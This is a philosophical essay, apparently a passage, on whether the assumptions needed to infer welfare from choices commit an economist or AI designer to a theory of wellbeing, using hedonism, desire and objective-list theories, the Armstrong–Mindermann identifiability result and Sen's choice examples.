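# Do the assumptions that link choice to welfare amount to a theory of wellbeing?

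## What must be assumed to get from choices to welfare, and which theories are at stake?

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers distinguish it from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but it can still be an open question whether giving was good for the giver.

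No instrument measures wellbeing directly, so anyone estimating it has to start from something else. Economists have mostly started from choices. Many AI researchers do the same. They record what people do, infer what they want, and build systems that act on the result. The term "inference system" covers any such method, from an economist's model of household saving to an AI assistant that learns its user's habits.

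Estimating welfare from choices requires premises that connect the two and that the choices themselves cannot confirm. These are bridging assumptions, which AI researchers call normative assumptions. The question is whether making them commits someone to a theory of wellbeing, or whether a system could leave the theory open and learn it. A theory of wellbeing is a general account of what is good for a person in itself and usually of why it is good. A designer who has picked one without noticing may build a system that confidently promotes the wrong thing.

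### From choice to preference to welfare

The usual inference from choice to welfare has two steps. First, if a person chose A when she could have had B, she prefers A to B. Second, if she prefers A to B, A is better for her. Economists call the first step revealed preference, and they often just assume the second. Dalton and Ghosal describe standard practice as treating the preferences that choices reveal as identical to the preferences that represent the person's best interest.

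Suppose a person spends 100 evenings at home with a phone and a novel within reach. She scrolls on 80 evenings and reads on 20. An observer needs to answer five questions before treating this count as any evidence of whether scrolling is better for her.

The novel was in the room, but reading it may not have been a real option every evening, since she may sometimes have been too tired to follow it or forgotten it was there. An observer who lists options she didn't really have will misread what she did.

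She may not have been choosing for her own sake. Perhaps she stays on her phone to reply to the late-night posts of a friend who is having a bad month. A system meant to promote her welfare, rather than her goals in general, needs a self-interest filter, a rule that sets aside choices made for other people or on principle.

An inference system's error model is the part that describes when and how choices depart from what is best for the chooser. For example, someone may pick up her phone each night for five minutes and be surprised to find that an hour has passed. The error model determines which of her choices count as mistakes. The assumption that people never make mistakes is also an error model, and a strong one.

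An observer must also decide which preference to trust when a person's preferences change over time. The woman who scrolls at eleven at night may regret it at seven the next morning. In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira favours the choices that a person later confirms. Someone else might favour the preference she had when she chose, and a count of the evenings she scrolls is compatible with either policy.

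The last assumption concerns how preference relates to welfare. Getting what she prefers may be what a person's welfare consists in (the constitutive view), or her preferences may indicate her welfare, which is something else (the evidential view). *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes how economists moved from the evidential view to the constitutive one. In 1920, Arthur Pigou held that welfare is made up of states of consciousness, and proposed using people's desires to measure those states in money. Later economists kept the desires but dropped the states of consciousness, and came to treat satisfied preference as welfare itself, a change an economist could make without altering any estimates.

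### Three theories of wellbeing

A theory of wellbeing identifies which things are good for people and explains what makes them good. Two theorists can agree about which things are good but disagree about why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hedonist and a desire theorist both think pleasurable experiences make a life go well, but the hedonist thinks they do so because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist because people want them.

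Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit someone who gets no enjoyment from it. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured pleasures mainly by intensity and duration. This oddly implies that an oyster with one faint, steady pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a human being who flourished for eighty years. J.S. Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by ranking some pleasures as higher in quality. Critics reply that whatever makes them higher, such as nobility, is then a good in its own right, and that Mill has therefore abandoned hedonism.

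The standard counterexample to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person, for life, whatever experiences she most valued, such as writing a great novel, without her ever knowing that none of it was real. If pleasure is all that matters, she should plug in, but many people think that would be a bad mistake. Hedonists reply that people who value real achievement for its own sake tend to get more pleasure out of life than people who chase pleasure, so hedonism itself may recommend having the intuition against the machine. The encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one thought experiment. For a hedonist, a choice is at most evidence of welfare, because people sometimes choose things that please them very little.

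Desire-satisfaction theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires come true. On the standard reading, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels anything. The machine therefore doesn't count against the theory, because someone who wanted to write a novel writes nothing on the machine, so her desire is not satisfied. Peter Railton gave another reason for the view, which is that what is good for someone must be able to attract her, at least if she were rational and aware. It seems strange to say that something benefits a person if it will never appeal to her.

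Desires that rest on ignorance are one problem for the simple theory. In Heathwood's example, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Heathwood thinks the theory can handle this case, since it implies that eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires. Derek Parfit's drug example is harder to handle. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake each day with a very strong desire for another dose, and then gives you that dose free every morning for life. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, this arrangement makes you better off. In another of Parfit's cases, you meet a sick stranger once and hope he recovers. He does, but you never hear of it, and the simple theory implies that his recovery improves your life.

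Many desire theorists therefore appeal to idealised desires, meaning what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. This excludes the desire for the cherry pie, but it can count desires the person does not have, such as one for caviar. James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he had a trained palate, but that giving it to him now would not benefit him. A common repair is to ask what the informed self would want for the actual self. But the informed self might despise the actual one and wish it ill, and if we stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual self, we have used the notion we set out to define. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose strongest wish is to count blades of grass. Full information might not change that wish. A theorist who insists that it would is probably assuming that grass-counting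 is a poor way to live whatever one wants.

Objective-list theorists assume that openly. They hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not people want or enjoy them. This explains what seems wrong with the grass-counter's life and with life on the machine. Some theorists give a deeper reason why the items belong on the list, such as that they perfect human nature, while others think the list needs no such reason. The usual counterexample is a person who knows a great deal and has devoted friends but neither wants nor enjoys any of it. Many people find it élitist to tell her that these things make her life go well. One response is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit only people who also want or enjoy them. Another is to accept that the theory is élitist but argue that it can still be true, and that a view about what is good for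 people does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it on them.

The borders between the theories are blurred. If a pleasure is an experience that one wants to continue, hedonism and the desire theory nearly merge. The encyclopedia entry argues that if something I do not want now can benefit me merely because I would want it under ideal conditions, the theory is really an objective list theory that uses desires to find out what is on the list. This matters for inference systems because "what the user would want if better informed" is a natural target for a designer to choose.

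### What a simplicity rule cannot settle

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. A machine then learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's behaviour and attempts to infer the reward function behind it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares this to revealed preference in economics.

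The method needs a behavioural model, an account of how a person's goals turn into her actions. Researchers mostly use one of three. In the first, the person acts optimally. In the second, she is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that she is more likely to choose an option the better it is, but sometimes chooses a worse one. In the third, she trades reward off against a measure of randomness in her behaviour. All three are very simple. Skalse and Abate regard them as false of human beings, and doubt that any realistic model will be free of error outside narrow domains.

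Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed what goes wrong when a machine has to learn the behavioural model as well as the preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all her rationality and all her biases. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. To rule out scarce data as the problem, they suppose that the observer knows π perfectly and so can predict everything she will do.

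Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore its input and always output π. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. A machine observing the behaviour can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy either. By a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals, whatever policy the machine adopts, it falls short on some candidate reward function by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

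Scientists meet this sort of thing all the time. Endlessly many theories fit any body of data, and the working remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest. The surprise in the paper is that the remedy fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Every compatible pair contains the policy, because running p on R produces π. A program for the pair is thus, with a few symbols added, a program for the policy, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then build three pairs straight from the policy, again for a few symbols each:

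- A planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the reward just described. She thwarts herself at every step.

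These absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. You can get another compatible pair by reversing the sign of both halves of whichever pair you believe is right. The reversed planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The reversed pair fits the behaviour perfectly and its description is almost no longer than the original's, but under it everything the person values counts as something she hates.

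Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold for "reasonable" languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They support the conjecture with cases such as anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A full description of a person would have to include how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects her in particular, and these details would make the description longer.

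One can doubt the conjecture. Perhaps the shortest way to describe what a person does is to describe her goals and how she pursues them, which would make the sensible pair about as short as the policy. But the pair would then be shorter than its rivals by at most the few symbols needed to add a minus sign, and a change of programming language could erase that difference. So the claim that simplicity does not help enough is safer than the conjecture.

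This matters to someone who attributes preferences in order to satisfy them, but not to someone who only wants to predict choices, since every compatible pair makes the same predictions. The essay *Preferences as an instinctive stance* stresses this difference in purpose when it discusses the result. Armstrong and Mindermann are not pessimistic about inferring preferences in order to satisfy them. People judge what others want and when they slip up every day, and they often agree, so they must already share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A few of those assumptions might be enough for a machine with plenty of data. Even then, the machine would have inferred only what a person wants. Her reward function can include her hopes for her children or for justice, so a further step is needed to get from it to her own welfare.

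### Assuming perfect rationality does not close the gap

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that irrationality is not the whole difficulty. Even if people were fully rational and the observer had unlimited data, they argue, choices could not show which situations are better for a person.

They write h(x|X) for how happy a person is when she picks x from the set of options X. Rationality means that she picks whichever x makes h(x|X) highest. Her choice therefore shows which option in X makes her happiest, but not whether she would be better off facing a different set, which is what a policymaker usually needs to know. Their theorem follows directly from this. It states that any pattern of choices is consistent with any situation being the one that makes her happiest.

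The example they use to drive this home is deliberately silly. Suppose a person's happiness is ordered like this:

h(death | only death available) > h(cake | both available) > h(death | both available)

A person might always choose cake over a painful death and yet be happiest if the death were unavoidable. Letting her choose between having both options and having only death would not reveal this, because the cake is still available while she makes that choice, so she chooses the set that contains it. Everyone rejects this hypothesis, but they do so from common sense about death rather than from her choices.

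Economists normally add menu independence, the assumption that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever else she could have had (h(x|X) = h(x|Y)). Kőszegi and Rabin think this is harmless in most cases, but they describe exceptions. Someone who always shares her money when she can may love to share, or she may share only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked. They also report that most experimental subjects would rather take $11 and give a stranger $25 than have $10 each, which looks like an absence of envy. In surveys, though, people say they are less satisfied with a settlement when the other side gets more, even if their own share stays the same. Perhaps they do mind getting less than others, but would mind even more being the sort of person who acts on that feeling. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* takes up this line of argument as the Non-Comparability Problem. It argues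 that when the act of choosing itself affects welfare, a choice that a person makes for herself differs in kind from the same choice made for her by a planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary, while Kőszegi and Rabin assume a perfectly rational planner but let welfare depend on the options that a person turned down. Allowing either is enough by itself to prevent choices from determining welfare.

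A modest assumption can be enough to identify both a mistaken belief and a preference. In a companion chapter, *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine someone who has just watched a fair coin land heads six times and now bets on tails, although a bet on heads would pay more. If we assume only that she likes money and does not care about coins for their own sake, her bet shows that she wrongly believes tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. She then asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she must like blueberries better. These inferences are possible because the coin's odds are known, so anyone can check her belief against them.

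### Eighty evenings out of a hundred

The woman with the phone and the novel offers no such check. Write ΔW for the welfare of an evening's scrolling minus the welfare of an evening's reading. With two options, the Boltzmann model makes the log-odds of scrolling (the natural logarithm of the ratio of scrolling to reading) equal to βΔW, where β measures how closely her behaviour tracks her welfare. Now add a term b for anything that moves her towards the phone without making scrolling any better for her:

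log-odds of scrolling = βΔW + b

She scrolls on 80 evenings and reads on 20, a ratio of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and the observer must decide how much of that number to attribute to welfare and how much to bias.

| What the observer assumes | β | b | ΔW | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She follows her welfare, with random slips | 1 | 0 | 1.386 | Scrolling |
| Something besides welfare pulls her to the phone | 1 | 2 | −0.614 | Reading |
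| She tends to do what is worse for her | −1 | 0 | −1.386 | Reading |
| Her welfare has no effect on what she does | 0 | 1.386 | Any value | Unknown |

Every row predicts 80 evenings in 100, so all of them fit the data equally well. The last two are smaller versions of the absurd pairs above, and most people would reject them. The serious disagreement is between the top two, because a sensible observer could hold either view and they lead to opposite advice for the woman.

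If she scrolled on 800 evenings out of 1,000, the observer could be more certain of the 1.386 but still wouldn't know how to divide it between ΔW and b. Observing her in different circumstances would also require another bridging assumption. Suppose she switches off notifications and the split falls to 50–50, so that the log-odds drop to zero. An observer who holds ΔW fixed will conclude that the notifications had been adding 1.386 to b. But perhaps they brought news of her friends, and scrolling without them is less good for her, in which case ΔW fell and b stayed the same. These figures also describe only evenings when she has both the phone and the novel to hand. They do not show how she would fare in a house without a phone, where she might enjoy reading more because there was nothing to resist.

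The formula also doesn't specify what W measures. A hedonist can read it as pleasure, a desire theorist as satisfied desire, and an objective-list theorist as some mix of friendship and knowledge, all without changing the fit to the hundred evenings. They are likely to disagree about b if setting it requires a view of what is good for people. An objective-list theorist might set b to 2 because reading so little seems a waste of the chooser's good mind, while a hedonist who learned how much the chooser enjoys her phone would set it back to 0.

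## When does an assumption count as a theory of wellbeing?

A designer who sets b to 2, and so concludes that reading is better for the woman with the phone, could be an objective-list theorist, a hedonist who has seen how bored she looks while scrolling, or a desire theorist who knows that she has deleted the app three times. We can't tell from the number alone which theory he holds, or whether he holds one. To judge whether choosing it commits him to a theory, we need a clearer idea of what a theory of wellbeing has to contain.

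### Which things are good, and why

The difference between constitutive and evidential claims applies to more than preferences. Someone who says that friendship matters for welfare may mean that welfare partly consists in having friends, or only that people with friends tend to be doing well. Her view of a hermit who has no friends, doesn't miss them and is thriving in every other way would show which she means. On the constitutive reading, his life still lacks something good, whereas on the evidential reading he is an exception to a reliable pattern. She can also leave the question open by calling friendship a marker of wellbeing, a term for anything that constitutes, produces or indicates welfare.

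A constitutive claim can still fall well short of a theory. Heathwood gives a preliminary list of goods, including happiness, knowledge, friendship and freedom, but calls it a partial theory because a complete one should also have principles for comparing them. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and deliberately leaves their relative importance open. They might all count equally, or a good life might be impossible without certain ones. An inference system will soon need a way to compare such goods if it has to advise someone choosing between an evening with friends and an evening working on her thesis.

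Roger Crisp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing, distinguishes two questions about welfare. The enumerative question is which things make up a person's welfare, and the explanatory question is what makes those things good for her. A hedonist and a desire theorist can both list pleasure among those things but disagree about why it is good. Woodard (2012) points out in *Classifying theories of welfare* that someone else might think it is good "because Dionysus made it so".

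Woodard complains that the usual division into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories mixes up the two questions. Hedonism looks like an answer to the enumerative question, but the word "objective" in "objective-list theory" describes an explanation. Fletcher agrees that the division is muddled and draws an analogy with religious ethics. The Ten Commandments list wrong actions, whereas divine-command theory explains what makes an action wrong. He thinks hedonism and objective-list theories are like the Commandments because they specify which things are good for people. The desire theory is like divine-command theory because it explains what makes something good for a person, but to know which things are good for her, we have to find out what she desires.

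Other philosophers include an explanation in every theory of wellbeing. Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, formulates hedonism as the view that something is basically good for you "if and only if and because" it is a pleasure you experience. The "because" means that hedonism explains why things are good for you as well as listing which things are. Lin (2022), in *Well‐being, Part 2*, likewise describes theories of wellbeing as attempts to identify the properties that make things good or bad for a person. Fletcher, however, allows for a hedonist who thinks that pleasure is the only good and that nothing further explains why. A designer who has settled which things are good for users in themselves therefore already has a theory by Fletcher's standard, but Lin's standard also requires an account of what makes those things good.

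For an inference system, the list matters more than the explanation. Two systems that promote only pleasure will give the same advice, even if their designers disagree about why pleasure is good. Woodard describes a similar possibility for desire. Someone could hold that Smith's welfare consists in whatever she desires, on the grounds that satisfying her desires fulfils her nature as an autonomous agent and that fulfilling one's nature is objectively valuable. A system based on this view would treat Smith exactly as a desire theorist's system would. The explanation affects the advice only when someone has to extend the list to a new kind of case.

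### Four degrees of commitment

An assumption can take someone part of the way to a theory of wellbeing. The four degrees below are based on the distinctions just described, but Crisp, Woodard and Fletcher do not use this classification.

| Degree | What the assumption does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is compatible with every theory | Someone who puts salt in her coffee by accident has not shown that salty coffee is better for her |
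| Narrowing | Excludes some theories and leaves several others | Only a person's experiences can be part of her welfare |
| Matching | Gives the same verdicts as one theory in all the cases met | Of two evenings, the one she rates as more enjoyable is better for her |
| Stating | States a theory | Something is good for a person in itself if and only if, and because, it is a pleasure she experiences |

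The salt example is neutral because every theorist can accept it for their own reasons. The hedonist notes that the coffee tasted foul, and the desire theorist that the woman wanted sugar. An objective-list theorist has no reason to put salty coffee on the list. The further claim that sweet coffee would have been better for her is not strictly neutral. Woodard counts welfare nihilism, the view that nothing is good for anyone, as a coherent theory that deserves discussion, and a nihilist would deny that any coffee was better. Designers can reasonably ignore nihilists, who have no use for estimates of welfare. Still, the example shows how little a strictly neutral assumption can contain. It justifies disregarding one cup of coffee but doesn't establish what to conclude from the others.

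The experience requirement is the example of a narrowing assumption. It excludes standard desire theories, on which a stranger's unseen recovery can benefit you, and any list of goods that includes real achievement as distinct from the feeling of achievement. It does not establish hedonism, because welfare might consist in some kind of happiness that is more than pleasure. It also doesn't settle what to say about Nozick's experience machine. Woodard mentions veridical hedonism, on which only pleasures taken in real things count, so a veridical hedonist accepts the experience requirement but can still refuse to plug in.

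Woodard pairs the experience requirement with a desire requirement, which limits welfare to the satisfaction of desires suitably related to the person's own. A theory can accept either, both or neither, and more than one theory fits each of the four combinations. For example, standard desire theories accept only the desire requirement, but so does a hybrid theory on which people benefit from getting things they both want and like. An enormous variety of theories reject both requirements, including the view that different things are good in themselves for different people. So a designer could make two substantial assumptions that narrow the options and still be some way from a theory.

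Narrowing assumptions can also look neutral. Some theories of welfare apply only to beings with fairly sophisticated minds, and Lin argues against them on the ground that they are false of newborns. This argument assumes that a newborn can be doing well or badly, which seems harmless.

The matching example is a rule for ranking evenings, and it contains no claim about what welfare is. A hedonist would accept its rankings as long as the ratings are accurate and the evenings have no important later effects. But if the woman enjoys her evenings with friends most, wants them most and gains the most knowledge and friendship from them, the rule's rankings fit all the theories. A match with hedonism shows a leaning towards it only if hedonists and supporters of the other theories disagree about some of the cases.

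### When a proxy becomes a theory in practice

Whether a matching assumption amounts to adopting a theory depends partly on what happens when the measure goes wrong. In *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, Baujard (2022) distinguishes two forms of welfarism, the view that how good a social situation is depends only on the wellbeing of the individuals in it. Ethical welfarism involves a theory of what wellbeing is and a justification for it, while technical welfarism concerns the measure that evaluators use. Most cost–benefit analyses, for instance, measure people's preferences by what they would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. An evaluator can use such a measure whatever she believes wellbeing is.

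Baujard reviews several accounts of how the theory and the measure are related. On the standard account, evaluators choose a theory and then apply it, so the technical stage adds no values. On the proxy account, the measure differs from wellbeing but correlates with it, and using it may do more for wellbeing than trying to measure wellbeing itself. On another account, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman's evidential view, evaluators use preferences as evidence of wellbeing under conditions that make them reliable. Baujard warns that the limits on what evaluators can observe may hide the most relevant information and lead them to choose policies that make most people worse off.

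She writes x for wellbeing as the theory defines it and y for the measure in use. People who rely on y expect it to rise and fall with x. A designer might believe that both enjoyment and friendship are good in themselves. In a simple case, x could be the woman's enjoyment of an evening on a scale from 0 to 10, plus 3 if she spends it with a friend. His system uses enjoyment ratings alone as y because they are easier to collect than facts about friendship.

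| Evening | Measure in use (y) | Welfare on the designer's theory (x) |
|---|---|---|
| At home with the phone | 5 | 5 |
| Dinner with friends | 8 | 11 |
| Sitting with a friend in hospital | 3 | 6 |

If the woman only ever chooses between the phone and dinner, x and y both favour dinner, and the shortcut doesn't make her worse off. But if her friend falls ill, the system ranks the phone above visiting the hospital, by 5 to 3, while the designer's own theory ranks the visit higher, by 6 to 5.

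Suppose the system acts on y, perhaps by arranging her evenings, and nobody ever revises it. She will stay at home with the phone, just as she would if a convinced hedonist had built the system. Since the designer's belief in friendship makes no difference to her life, there is good reason to say that he has adopted hedonism in practice.

The case against is that someone can drop a proxy when it fails without changing his view of what welfare is. In the hospital example, the designer can say that y was wrong because he has a standard, x, to judge it by. He can then add a question about friends to the system and keep all his beliefs about welfare. A hedonist who accepts the ratings, and has allowed for later guilt or relief, has no such standard, because on his view the ratings left nothing out. The hospital example might persuade him otherwise, but he would then have to change his view of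 what is good for people.

This reply shows that the designer isn't a hedonist, but I think it fails as a defence of his system. His freedom to abandon the proxy helps the woman only if someone can notice the failure and act on it. If the designer judges the system by its ratings, he will see a 5 where he might have seen a 3 and conclude that the system is working. Someone has to check the advice against something other than y, such as what the woman says about it afterwards, and have the power to change the rule. Without that, a matching assumption amounts in practice to adopting one theory's answer to the enumerative question for the cases the system handles, though not the theory's explanation.

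### Kolmar's case against neutrality

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that economists cannot infer welfare from behaviour without substantive assumptions about what people should value. He calls the absence of such assumptions value neutrality, and he applies his argument to both standard revealed-preference theory and its behavioural extensions. If he is right, a designer cannot avoid these assumptions by deferring to people's behaviour.

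Kolmar names five dimensions along which behaviour does not determine welfare, and calls this the triangulation problem. The example of the woman with the phone can illustrate his abstract labels.

- The partitioning of the alternative space is the way an observer divides up what she could do. Scrolling might be one option, or messaging a friend and watching strangers' videos might be two.
- The preference domain is what her preferences are about. They might concern only her own evenings, or also her friend's recovery.
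- The choice rule connects her preferences to what she does. She might look for the best option or settle for the first one that seems good enough.
- The social technology is presumably the way her choices combine with other people's to produce outcomes. She and her friends might all be on their phones because the others are, and all prefer to meet in person.
- The phenomenological mapping runs from her preferences to her experience. Two people with the same preferences might feel quite differently when they get what they prefer.

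As a sixth problem, Kolmar adds that people haven't experienced some of their options. If the woman has never spent a month without a phone, her choices can't reflect what such a month would be like for her.

An economist who wants to rank outcomes by welfare has to settle these matters somehow. Kolmar argues that this requires commitments about value rationality, meaning what people ought to care about and what counts for their welfare. He concludes that no version of the theory is both definite enough to rank outcomes and neutral about value rationality. His further conclusion, the collapse thesis, is that revealed-preference welfare economics is presented as subjectivist but is an objectivist theory in normative use, because every usable version contains objectivist commitments in its auxiliary assumptions. By these commitments he means "attitude-independent claims about what is basically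 good for the agent".

### From a value commitment to an objective theory

The attack on neutrality is easier to accept than the collapse thesis. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin defends a related but more limited position. He argues that welfare economists' value judgements are not few, easy to spot or always separable from their factual claims, as many of them have thought. But he also rejects the extreme view that facts and values are never separable. If he is right, we should not be surprised to find value judgements among assumptions that look merely technical.

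Mongin also distinguishes an evaluative statement from a value judgement. An actor playing Hamlet makes the same statements as Hamlet but doesn't judge them to be true. Similarly, an economist can write that if late-night scrolling is a mistake, reading is better for the woman. She uses evaluative words without judging that scrolling is a mistake. Someone who builds a system that locks the phone at eleven can less easily claim to be making no such judgement, because he relies on it even if he denies it in the documentation.

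Even a sincere value judgement need not be an objective theory, and Kolmar's dimensions can involve quite different degrees of commitment. Suppose an observer separates messaging from watching videos because the woman says she cares about her friends and doesn't care about the videos. This is a substantive decision, but it relies on her own attitudes, and hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could all accept it. Now suppose he instead separates them because he thinks people ought to care about friendship, whether or not they do. If he also counts the messages as better for her on that ground, he is making a claim about what is good for her that doesn't depend on her attitudes, which contradicts the simple desire theory.

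A defender of the collapse thesis could reply that the rule "go by what she cares about" is attitude-independent, since the observer didn't get it from her. But this reply would make every theory objectivist. Even the desire theorist's central principle, that satisfying people's desires is good for them, doesn't depend on people wanting it to be true. Woodard avoids this problem by calling a theory subjective if it explains why things are good for a person entirely in terms of her attitudes, whether or not she believes that explanation.

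The mapping from preferences to experience gives Kolmar a better case. An observer who says that only the felt results of a choice count towards welfare is making a claim about what is good for people, and its truth does not depend on whether they agree. This is the experience requirement again, a narrowing assumption, but it favours hedonism over a list of goods that includes achievement or knowledge. Fletcher argues that hedonism is attitude-independent in an important sense. He gives the example of an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. Hedonism implies that any pleasure he does feel is good for him, although he doesn't want it. Reichlin, by contrast, groups hedonism with desire theories as attitude-dependent. If Fletcher is right, everything Kolmar alleges could be true of an economist who is a hedonist.

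The word "objective" causes some of the trouble. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* separates several meanings that philosophers have run together, including "not up to the subject", "not a mental state" and "a proper matter for interference by others". Kolmar's definition is closest to the first. Pleasure is a mental state, but whether it is good for someone may not be up to her. An objectivist commitment in his sense also doesn't give anyone permission to take away her phone. Woodard uses the word differently, reserving it for explanations that appeal to objective values. He classifies an explanation purely in terms of biological function as naturalist, although it too makes welfare independent of a person's attitudes.

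Kolmar's argument is stronger if we consider all the assumptions together. A usable system has to settle all of his dimensions, and several narrowing assumptions together may exclude far more than any one of them does. If the combined assumptions rank every option the system meets, the ranking might match a single theory. But a ranking of options doesn't show which things are good in themselves. Dinner with friends may rank above an evening with the phone because of the enjoyment, the friendship or the satisfied desire, and the ranking is the same in each case. To turn the ranking into a theory of wellbeing, someone has to add a constitutive claim about what is good in itself.

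Many economists have already adopted a theory of wellbeing by treating satisfied preference as welfare itself. The collapse thesis applies best to them. They say that only a person's own preferences determine what is good for her. If they then fill a gap by deciding what she ought to prefer, they are no longer using the theory they profess, and the people they advise can't tell this from the results. An economist who treats preferences only as evidence of welfare makes no such claim. She still needs to defend her judgement about when the evidence is good, but she can make it without saying what welfare is.

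## Does deciding what a choice was about limit what can be good for the chooser?

An economist first has to say what each preference was for, whether she treats preferences as welfare itself or only as evidence of it. "Scrolling" and "reading" are an observer's labels for what the woman did on her hundred evenings. Another observer might write "keeping a friend company" for some of them. Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes to record, and which of the woman's choices bear on her own welfare rather than her friend's. Either decision can exclude a theory of wellbeing before anyone looks at the data.

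### The second-largest slice

In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a slice of cake before somebody else does. She takes the small slice when the only other one is medium, but takes the medium slice when a large one is also available. If the options are simply slices of cake, her choices break a basic rule of choice theory called the contraction property. Under this rule, if you choose an option from a set, you should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Since she took the medium slice from all three, she should also take it when the large one is gone. No ranking of the three slices could produce both choices.

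Now suppose she is being polite and never takes the largest slice on the plate. If we label the options "largest" and "second largest", she does the same thing both times. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In another of his examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays away when the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine. She does so because of what she has learned about her host from the longer menu, not because of a rule of manners, and tea at his house is no longer the outcome she took it for.

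According to Hudík's *When x Becomes x′*, choice theorists have no systematic way to decide when an option on one menu is the same as an option on another, and rely on intuition and skill in modelling. An observer could always describe options more finely, but Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out a drawback. If "the medium slice when a large one is available" is a different option from "the medium slice when it is the largest", the two menus no longer overlap. The guest then satisfies the contraction property whatever she takes, because it no longer applies to her. Her choice between two slices also stops being evidence about which of three would be better for her. Both problems come from giving up menu independence, an assumption that Kőszegi and Rabin thought harmless in most cases.

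The philosopher John Broome looked for a limit on redescription. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences go round in a circle. But Maurice says that he would look like a coward if he turned down the mountains to stay at home. If we treat "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" as two outcomes, he has a consistent ranking:

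home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of the mountains

Broome worried that anyone could excuse any circular preferences in this way. He proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could count them as different but require Maurice to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference.

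Baccelli and Mongin show that Broome's phrase "makes it rational" has two readings, and whether letting a difference count is a judgement about value may depend on which one we use. On the thin reading, an observer only has to check that the guest's choices are consistent, supposing she wants to be polite. On the thick reading, he also has to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness at all. The thick reading plainly requires a value judgement, but that judgement is about what it makes sense to care about, and good manners might be worth caring about even if they do the guest no good.

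James Dreier, another philosopher, suggested asking Maurice. If Maurice had never noticed the circle, or doesn't care how staying at home compares with that particular alternative, his preferences really are irrational. Baccelli and Mongin also prefer to go by the person's actual preferences, because a reason an observer thinks up may not be the one that moved her. Still, the observer has to know what to ask. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences, but because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. An observer who asked her only about the mountains would miss the distinction that matters to her.

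The distinctions drawn between outcomes limit what welfare can depend on, whoever draws them. A welfare function assigns one number to each description, so two outcomes with the same description must be equally good for the person. If the record lists only the sizes of the slices, the guest's welfare cannot be lowered by her embarrassment at taking the biggest one, the frustration of her desire to be polite, or the loss of some virtue on an objective list. Finer descriptions allow any of these to matter, and an observer can still give both outcomes the same value. Separating two outcomes and provisionally assuming they are equally good is therefore safer than merging them. The observer can drop that assumption if he finds evidence against it, but once he has merged the outcomes he has nowhere to record the evidence.

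### Outcomes that feel the same

A designer might decide to merge all outcomes that feel the same to the person. This is a way of building in the experience requirement. Write s for a complete history of the world, including what goes on in people's minds, and e(s) for the woman's experiences in that history, exactly as they feel to her. Her welfare W then depends on her experiences alone:

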